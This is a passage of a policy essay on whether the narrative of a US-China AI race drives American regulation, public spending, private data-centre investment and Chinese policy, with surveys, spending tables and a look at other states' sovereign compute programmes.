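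How much regulation would shrink America's lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose America leads by seven months and then requires a safety test that takes a month. Every later model comes out a month late, so the lead falls to six months and stays there. But if a rule slows research by a tenth, America loses about 1.2 months every year, and the lead is gone in about six years. People who say regulation will make America lose to China are usually describing the second kind of rule. Most proposals for testing look more like the first, although a company might well disagree about how much of its researchers' time the tests would take.

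California's SB 1047 was one such proposal. It would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message he gave other reasons, chiefly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He had also spoken of a chilling effect on the industry, but he may have been worried about AI companies moving to other states, such as Texas, rather than about China.

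A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. So the campaign may have helped weaken regulation in California, but it did not prevent it, and the argument about China seems to have mattered less than the one about business.

Congress tested the race argument more directly in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it America would lose the race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters of the ban joined the majority once they had lost. Still, senators of both parties voted against the ban despite the tying of AI leadership to national security, which Abiri writes creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful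 regulation". In December Trump renewed the effort with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

Abiri's examples also include Democrats who wanted to win the race and thought that well-designed rules would help. When Chuck Schumer, then leader of the Senate's Democrats, proposed a framework for regulating AI in 2023, he warned that China's Communist Party might otherwise set the rules. The race narrative makes it politically risky to appear indifferent to American leadership, but politicians who accept it can still disagree about whether a safety test threatens that leadership.

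### DeepSeek and the order that Trump had already promised to revoke

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Sacks said R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies".

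But Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order, six months before DeepSeek released R1. The release gave the administration a better argument for a decision it had already made.

Investors drew a different lesson. After DeepSeek reported a low training cost, they wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January. If AI companies had turned out to need fewer chips, the case for compute as the decisive resource would have been weaker. Most people in Washington saw the model as confirmation of what they already thought. Those who wanted less regulation said that America could no longer afford it, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that export controls had become even more important. The surprise changed few people's positions, though it probably made them more insistent.

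### Writing the AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The government then invited comments on the plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, at least once in every proposal, according to Transformer. Google and OpenAI both wanted federal rules to override state rules. Anthropic warned that an energy shortage might force American developers to move abroad, and asked the government to remove barriers to the rapid use of AI. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly.

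The final plan, released in July 2025, gave the companies much of what they had asked for. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of data centres, pressure on states not to regulate, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. It left out OpenAI's request on copyright.

Trump had named dominance as the goal before the companies wrote their submissions, and Google's submission welcomed that goal in his own words. Companies that want something from a government will describe it in the terms the government has announced. The number of references to China in OpenAI's submission may therefore be better evidence of what OpenAI thought the White House wanted to hear than of companies persuading the White House that it was in a race.

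Lobbying could still have shaped the details. A president who wants dominance has to decide whether that requires cheap electricity, a ban on state laws or more research grants, and companies had well-prepared answers. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that combining economic and security goals wins American AI companies patronage from their own government and potentially from many others. A participant in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* discussion denied that the race drives most American policy, and thought people overemphasize it because it is simpler than the economics. Both could be right, since the race narrative could explain few policy decisions and still affect which firms benefit from them.

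### What the government has paid for

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI had lobbied for an increase by pointing to China, and both won large contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI. The request slightly more than doubled, well short of the fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending that Schmidt's commission had asked for. In 2024 it was only about 0.2 per cent of the Pentagon's full request of $842 billion.

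The Pentagon had some reason to buy AI before the race narrative took hold. It started Project Maven in April 2017, three months before China published its plan to lead the world in AI. The project later produced the targeting system used against Iran. Military planners were already worried about Chinese and Russian weapons, and AI was one of several technologies they hoped would restore America's advantage. The race narrative probably then increased the budget for AI.

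Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Congress that the country that "most rapidly and effectively integrate[s] new technology into war-fighting wins". This was a claim about how technology spreads within an armed force, so it wasn't really about compute either. The argument also suited his company, which prepared data for military AI and didn't make chips.

The government's largest payment for computing hardware was the $39 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside for grants to chip factories. Members of Congress argued that America needed the act to stay ahead of China. But the pandemic had left car factories idle for lack of ordinary chips, and nearly all the most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China might attack. Both problems would have favoured some kind of subsidy even if nobody had expected AI to matter. Much of the money went to factories that make chips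 for phones, cars and weapons as well as for AI.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that begins by describing a race for global technology dominance and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to use AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. It appropriated no money, which only Congress can do, and much of the platform was to consist of machines and data the department already had.

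The Genesis Mission is a programme to use AI for science, although it has been compared with the Manhattan Project. It is not the push for AGI that a commission advising Congress had recommended a year earlier. Like the Soviet missile-defence programmes, it includes a good deal of existing work under a grand title.

### Private spending on data centres

Stargate was planned as a commercial project, although Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank beside him. The companies planned to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, and OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI. The money was to come from the companies and other investors, including MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. Trump offered help with electricity supply, but he didn't create the demand for the data centres.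 The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a supercomputer called Stargate, and builders were already at work on the first site in Texas when Trump spoke.

Spending by the largest technology companies is greater still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count after first-quarter earnings cited by Tom's Hardware. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported, and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. These figures include some spending outside AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

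| | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon AI request, 2024** | $1.8 billion | Government |
| **CHIPS Act factory grants, over several years** | $39 billion | Government |
| **Stargate, planned over four years** | $500 billion | Companies and investors |
| **Four largest technology companies, 2025** | $410 billion | Companies |
| **The same companies, planned for 2026** | $725 billion | Companies |

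The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 400 times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024. The Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems, mostly drones, was larger, at $13.4 billion, but still less than 2 per cent of what the companies planned to spend.

Customer demand accounts for part of the growth in spending. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters cited a source saying that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these reports are roughly right, OpenAI's sales more than tripled while spending by the four large companies rose by 77 per cent. Sales growing this fast give a company enough reason to build even without a foreign rival.

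Yet $725 billion is also more than five times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are building for sales they expect in later years, and narratives can shape those expectations. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in 2024 that the risk of spending too little on AI was far greater than the risk of spending too much. This is close to the reasoning of a government in an arms race. He may have believed that compute would decide who prevailed, but his main rivals were other American companies: Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta.

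The belief that compute is decisive may have raised private investment a great deal, while the belief in a race with China may have raised it very little. Washington had been talking about a Chinese challenge in AI since 2017, but spending on data centres surged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and showed companies that they could sell the product. Even without any talk of a race with China in 2024, Google would still have risked people asking a chatbot instead of using its search engine.

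The China narrative could still have affected private building through government policy. Officials who want to win a race may approve power plants sooner, open federal land to data centres or leave AI companies unregulated. We don't know how much extra building this produced. Suppose these policies raised the spending planned for 2026 by 5 per cent. The increase would be about $36 billion, twenty times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024. A government narrative could therefore have had its largest effect on compute through private spending, even if companies would have spent 95 per cent of the total anyway.

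The government's support for the AI industry has had limits. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He added that if one leading company failed, others would take its place. A government that believed the country's survival depended on winning the race might have been less willing to let a leading company fail.

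Most of the American build-up would probably have happened without a rival state. This favours the amplifier hypothesis, but with much less amplification than in Germany, where the theory of sea power helped to double the planned fleet. The narrative's effect is easier to see in the restrictions on China's chips than in the number of chips in America.

### Experiments with the race story

Researchers can measure a story's effect more directly in an experiment than from history, because they decide at random who hears it. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. They published the results in 2019 in a report that includes *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by GovAI, then a research group at Oxford. All the participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while the others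 also read one of three short news articles.

One article argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council. Another warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The last gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements, that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse, and that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it lost some of its advantages.

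The nationalist article had no detectable effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, according to GovAI, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. Hawking's had no clear effect on either answer. If the danger of war changed people's minds, this difference is odd, because both articles described that danger. Perhaps participants found Musk more persuasive on technology, or the result was partly due to chance, since three articles and two statements made six comparisons in which an effect could have appeared by chance.

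The experiment does not rule out that the race story influences the public, because even the control group had read that an arms race was beginning. It measured what a further argument adds once people have accepted the race. To measure the effect of the story itself, the researchers would have needed a group that had read nothing about a race. The groups, of about 500 people each, were also too small to reliably detect an effect below roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and one short article may well have a smaller effect.

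Participants did not see investment and cooperation as opposites. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, with a correlation of −0.05 across the whole sample and a still weak −0.12 among those who read Musk's warning, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. Whichever article people had read, between 12 and 14 per cent didn't answer or said they didn't know, so the articles do not seem to have discouraged people from answering.

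In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the participants to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. About 46 per cent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52 per cent rated Chinese research that highly. The difference was small, but it suggests that in 2018 many Americans already thought their country was behind, although American researchers and companies led on most measures. The nationalist article may have had little effect partly because participants had already heard its claims.

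### From public opinion to policy

Later surveys show that support for American leadership in AI depends heavily on whether the question includes a trade-off. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 per cent rated it 10 out of 10 and 72 per cent rated it at least 6. RAND took this as support for the administration's position, but its question included no trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when Change Research had voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

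TIME reported a similar result in 2024, when a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing ahead without regulation to compete with China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a March 2026 poll in which safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. A campaign by artists, who want copyright protection, paid for that poll.

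The most recent experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical policies whose features were varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation, but in China the preference for safety was not quite statistically significant. The preference for international rules is some evidence against the claim that the public insists on a national race, although the experiment didn't test the race narrative itself and participants weren't told that a rival might break the rules.

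RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that caring about American leadership comes from interest in the technology, while worry about Chinese leadership comes from general views of China. This is plausible, though the survey can't show what caused either attitude. Whatever their views of China, Americans downloaded the Chinese company DeepSeek's app more than any other in both major app stores in January 2025.

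People can want their country to lead and still want strict rules, and politicians and executives often want both. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that many of the most powerful people in AI believe both that development must slow down and that America must beat China. It describes these positions coming into conflict in June and July 2026, before the wider argument over a slowdown that autumn.

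The federal government has adopted less regulation than these polls suggest voters want. A majority can mildly prefer safety rules without choosing a candidate on that basis, while a company that expects to lose billions from the rules will spend heavily to stop them. Snyder found the same imbalance behind imperial expansion. Leading the Future, a political fund, raised over $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that the fund says would help China.

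Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans thought it important for America to be the leader in AI, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. A Republican president who talks about winning the race therefore has a fairly receptive audience among Republicans, even if most of the country would accept second place in return for stricter rules.

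## Is China racing, and has American talk made it race?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the Chinese board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in a match near Shanghai that the Chinese authorities barred broadcasters from showing live. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

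AlphaGo probably made China's 2017 AI plan more ambitious, but Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, which they may well have begun before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The Obama administration had also published reports on AI policy in October 2016. American talk of a race with China is a poor explanation for the 2017 plan, because most of that talk came after it. Transformer recounts that Americans began to fear losing such a race in 2017, when they noticed the plan.

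### What Beijing has said and funded

The Chinese wording of the 2030 goal can mean either "the main" or "a major" centre of AI innovation, so how ambitious the plan sounds depends partly on the translator. The planners also wanted "a safer, more comfortable and convenient society". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) quotes this aim alongside the goal of leadership. The planners listed supercomputing among the conditions for progress in AI, along with big data, sensor networks and brain science.

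Compute became more prominent in the 2020s. In February 2022, eight months before the American chip controls, the Chinese government approved a national computing network called "East Data, West Compute". It has eight hubs and is meant to move data processing from crowded eastern cities to provinces where land and electricity are cheap. In October 2023 six ministries described computing power as a new kind of productive force and set a target for expanding it. Chinese companies with a commercial interest in compute also promote it. In a 2022 index, the research firm IDC, the server maker Inspur and Tsinghua University claimed that each extra point on a country's computing score went with 0.18 per cent more GDP. Rich countries can afford more servers, so the correlation is weak evidence of how much servers add to GDP.

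By mid-2024 the state had put about 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion) directly into the hubs, less than Alibaba alone invested in the third quarter of 2026. Local governments and companies built many more data centres. In early 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle, often because it had unsuitable chips or was too far from customers. Any province that built a data centre to impress Beijing was seeking prestige, as states do when they buy flagships for show.

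In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through industry, consumer services, health care and government. It listed eight kinds of support, with compute third, after models and data and ahead of open-source software and skilled people. According to Transformer, the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion. On this view, compute is essential infrastructure, but having the most of it doesn't determine which country leads the world.

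The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The 2021 plan had no such line. The Chinese term can mean AGI in the American sense or AI with many uses, so the line could refer to an early AGI programme or to research on more versatile models. Transformer reads it as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach.

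Beijing has committed itself much more clearly to making its own chips. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The largest figure for AI itself is the 1 trillion yuan in loans and other finance that the state-owned Bank of China promised companies in January 2025, to be provided over five years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a government investment in AI and robotics, but the money was not from the government's budget. Spread evenly, it would come to 200 billion yuan a year, about a fifth of what Chinese companies are expected to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, expects any larger state investment to go mainly to chips rather than to the laboratories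 that build the best models.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He adds that the stronger versions of the story, in which China is racing America to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance, come almost exclusively from the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In his view, the race to AGI is mainly between American companies, many of which gain investment or lighter regulation by invoking China.

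He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, set out some of the evidence in a 2025 article in The Wire China. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not reach it. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a large investment in a Manhattan-type project. Reforms that Xi Jinping and the Politburo drafted in 2024 led to a law promising private companies stronger rights. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see this as a possible move away from state-led innovation, which would fit poorly with preparing for a national crash programme.

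Transformer adds that the government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, a step it considers necessary for a serious state project. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that AGI will come from training language models on ever more chips. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, believe that AGI requires a body that can act in the physical world. If the government adopted their view, it would put more money into robots and less into enormous data centres.

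Beijing's support for open models also suggests that it doesn't expect the first superintelligence to rule the world. A government that did would be unlikely to let its best companies publish models that Americans can download. But publishing also helps a company that is behind win users, and Beijing could stop it if a Chinese company took the lead.

China does want to lead in AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point make a lasting lead possible. He expects officials who consider superintelligence a fantasy to take some of the same steps as those who believe in it, because they want to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. That makes motives hard to infer from actions. If Beijing buys a million chips to make its factories more efficient, Washington may take that as the start of a sprint to AGI. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments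 had disagreed vastly about how destructive the weapons were.

Rendall and colleagues built on his argument in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that even America has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. If American talk nevertheless provoked China into racing, they warn, America might lose, the rivalry might lead to a nuclear war, or one side might build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

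Their paper explains why such a race would be dangerous more fully than it explains how talk would start one. In the game between two states, American essays about superintelligence might make the prize (V) look bigger to China, and American promises to build it first would lower the apparent chance of restraint (p). But Chinese leaders have had access to both since at least 2024, and no national AGI programme prompted by either has become public.

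### Reasons to suspect a race

Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. That September he described a path from AGI to superintelligence. Ten days later, NBC News reported that such talk was growing in China and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues cite the NBC report as evidence against their own view. The founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading AI company, have similar ambitions to Wu's.

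Americans are no longer the only people who talk about building superintelligence. But Wu's reasons were commercial. He told investors that AGI could affect work that makes up about half of the world's GDP. None of this shows that he or Beijing expects AGI to give China power over America.

China's leaders also referred to general AI before the Five-Year Plan. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for attention to general AI's development and risks. This was well before Aschenbrenner's essay or the American proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project", so ChatGPT is a more likely cause of their interest than American theories of world power.

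Public documents are weak evidence of what a secretive government intends. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had secretly built a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips, a type of machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Some of its sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. Its goal was chips, not AGI, but it shows that Beijing can keep a large technical programme quiet for years.

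An AGI programme would be harder to hide. It would probably need huge data centres, which satellites can photograph, and many of the country's best researchers. If those researchers suddenly stopped publishing, foreigners might infer that a secret programme was under way, as Georgy Flyorov did from the silence of American physicists in 1942. There is already some secrecy. Amadori and colleagues mention reports that the authorities warned Chinese AI leaders against travelling to America, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The warning could be meant to protect a national AGI project, or just ordinary trade secrets.

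*AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives a more specific sign to look for. *Against racing to AGI* cites it as predicting an AGI race without endorsing one. In the scenario, Beijing starts in mid-2026 to pool its companies' research and gather its new chips at one giant site. Transformer found no such move in spring 2026, and that autumn Alibaba and Tencent were still reporting record investments of their own.

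The evidence for an arms race is stronger in military AI. In a 2017 study for CNAS, Elsa Kania found that Chinese strategists were closely following American plans to use AI and robots in war, and that they took AlphaGo as evidence that a machine could outthink a human commander. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms. Chinese planners were responding to American military plans, while their American counterparts worried about Chinese weapons. But drones and targeting software need far less compute than a race to superintelligence would, so this arms race could continue even if nobody in Beijing believed in AGI.

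### How much China spends, and why it isn't more

Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and about $193 billion in 2027. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) also gives private AI investment in China and the United States. The figures for cloud companies in the table below come from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. They compare Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu with their American counterparts, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

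| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **AI infrastructure investment, 2026 forecast** | $139 billion | about $800 billion |
| **Private investment in AI, 2025** | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
| **Cloud companies' capital spending: growth in the second quarter of 2026** | 105% | 88% |
| **The same: growth over the past four quarters** | 30% | 76% |
| **The same: share of cloud revenue over the past four quarters** | 111% | 119% |
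| **The same: share of total revenue in the second quarter of 2026** | 25% | 33% |

China invests about a sixth as much as America in AI infrastructure. That is roughly 0.7 per cent of its economy, compared with 2.6 per cent in America. But relative to their cloud revenue, the Chinese companies spend nearly as much as the American ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent and Google each put about 40 per cent of their revenue into AI infrastructure, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Tencent earns much less than Google, so its lower spending doesn't seem to reflect a lack of ambition.

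A shortage of chips also held spending down. According to Rhodium Group, Tencent's capital spending declined in 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips. In 2026 the chipmaker SMIC supplied more of them and Nvidia's H200 became easier to obtain. Tencent then spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025, which suggests that it had wanted to spend more before supply improved. Some of the growth in Chinese spending reflects higher memory chip prices, and customer demand has also grown.

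ByteDance contributes most to this year's increase. In May it planned to spend over 200 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the title is in Singapore dollars) has since reported discussions of spending 400 to 500 billion yuan, or up to US$70 billion. That figure comes from unnamed sources and may change, so estimates of the Chinese total are uncertain too. Some of the money is for data centres in Thailand and Finland, which ByteDance can use but Beijing doesn't control.

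Alibaba is also spending faster than it planned. It promised at least 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud computing over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Wu has since suggested that this may be too little, according to CIW's *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs*. In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan, a rate of about 200 billion a year.

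Chinese companies may not be able to keep this up. Revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8 per cent of this year's investment. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after their investments in 2025, but were 16 billion short in the first half of 2026. American companies have the same problem but can borrow more easily on the bond market. Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks a lack of finance will probably limit China more than a lack of chips in the long run.

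Scarcity therefore explains much of the gap between Chinese and American companies, but not why the state has left Chinese labs to raise most of their own money. Shares in Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax have fallen to about a tenth of their peak. If the government expected one of these companies to win control of the future, it could hardly leave that company's survival to the stock market. If Beijing starts paying for the largest training runs when private investors won't, that will be better evidence of a national race than anything in its plans so far.

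### Did China respond to the words or the controls?

China has responded to America many times since 2018. The table lists some of the clearest cases.

| American step | Chinese step that followed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, 2018–19** | Second chip fund, October 2019 | Controls, added to an older policy |
| **Chip controls, October 2022** | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, December 2022, and a third chip fund, May 2024 | Controls |
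| **Wider chip controls, 2 December 2024** | Ban on selling gallium and germanium to America, 3 December 2024 | Controls |
| **Commerce secretary's remarks on chip sales, 15 July 2025** | Pressure on companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, August 2025 | Words, along with security worries |
| **AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025** | Action plan for global AI governance, 26 July 2025 | Possibly words |

The mineral ban of December 2024 is the easiest to interpret, because it came within a day of the new American controls and covered materials used in chipmaking. The chip funds are harder to interpret, since China set up the first one before any of these restrictions. The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first. If the third had been larger than the second by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion. On this crude estimate, the controls of 2022 added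 only 44 billion yuan, or 13 per cent of the fund. The true effect could be much larger, because companies and local governments also pay for chip development, and because the second fund may already have been a response to the measures against ZTE and Huawei.

American controls also changed what Chinese companies bought. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance was giving a larger share of its budget to domestic chips, to reduce geopolitical risk and comply with Beijing's wishes. Chinese chipmakers would have struggled to win this business while Nvidia could sell freely. In the short run, though, the controls left China with less compute than it would otherwise have bought, as Tencent's experience in 2025 shows. China responded to the loss of American chips by trying to do without them, which doesn't require having as many chips as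 America.

The best evidence that American words mattered comes from July 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that America wasn't selling China its best chips, or even its third best, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The remark was probably not the only reason, since Beijing also said it feared hidden weaknesses in the chips and already wanted to help Huawei. Lutnick was giving an unusually frank version of David Sacks's theory that America wins when the world depends on its technology, and China seems to have believed him and bought fewer American chips.

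China responded more mildly to the AI Action Plan. Three days after the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance, Premier Li Qiang called for "global solidarity" on AI at a conference in Shanghai. The organisers had scheduled the event long before, and China had published proposals on global AI governance in 2023, so Li was probably not replying to Washington alone. China could also gain support abroad by sounding more cooperative than America. At the same conference, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it is consistent with the worry that talk of a race makes states less careful even when it doesn't make them build more.

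American talk and export controls partly overlap as causes. A belief about compute helped bring about the 2022 controls, and China responded by spending more on chips. The narrative therefore probably enlarged China's chip programme through American policy, whether or not anyone in Beijing believed AGI was close. The controls also made the talk more believable. A Chinese official could have dismissed a speech about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" if the speaker's government hadn't banned the sale of the best chips to China three weeks later.

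In November 2026 Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad full of Nvidia chips. Tencent and Alibaba warned that this would slow their growth in AI. They will most likely respond by buying more Chinese chips, and Beijing by subsidising more factories to make them, as it has done since 2014. Pooling the companies' chips for a single AGI project would be a new policy.

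## Why do other states buy computing power?

Most of the governments that have bought AI chips since 2023 have no realistic chance of overtaking America or China. oiip argues that hardly any other state could secure every layer of the technology, from chips to finished models, however much it spent. The rest can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms, which oiip calls "managed dependency". Yet Abu Dhabi, Brussels, Delhi and London have announced large programmes. They usually call their goal sovereign AI, meaning AI models or compute under the state's own control.

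| Buyer | Stated reason | Commitment | Built so far | Who runs the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Arab Emirates (UAE)** | An economy less dependent on oil | $30 billion for a first gigawatt, with up to 5 planned | First 200 megawatts almost finished in October 2026 | G42, an Emirati company, with American partners |
| **European Union** | A place in the AI race, with less reliance on foreign suppliers | A €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | No gigafactory, but smaller public machines such as JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 chips | Public bodies now, mixed consortia later |
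| **India** | Affordable compute for researchers and start-ups | About $1.25 billion over five years, less than half of it for compute | About 38,000 chips on offer by early 2026 | Private cloud companies, which the state subsidises |
| **United Kingdom** | Economic growth and public research | £1 billion for AI compute and £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 chips | A university |

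Nvidia designed most of these chips, and a Taiwanese company made them.

The Emirati programme is by far the largest of the four and the easiest to exaggerate. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, at $30 billion. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives nearly the same figure for the whole 5-gigawatt campus. Reuters' version is more plausible, because the other works out at about $6 billion per gigawatt, which wouldn't even pay for the chips. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned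 campus, are almost finished.

Saudi Arabia started at the same time with smaller plans. Its sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025. According to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026), Humain agreed with Nvidia to build up to 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, beginning with 18,000 chips.

### Security, profit, independence and rank

A government could want computing power for security, profit or prestige, or to depend less on American or Chinese suppliers. What it gives up is better evidence of its motives than what it announces, because governments cite all four in their announcements. For example, a government that mainly wanted independence would pay more or accept worse chips to avoid relying on one country.

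Reuters reports that the UAE, by contrast, agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away."

In return, the UAE got a better position in the American alliance system. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military* that in July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government, G42 and other approved companies import advanced AI chips without a licence. The department moved the UAE into an export category that includes NATO members but not Israel or Saudi Arabia, and gave as one reason the country's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Senator Elizabeth Warren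 suspected a less strategic reason. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company.

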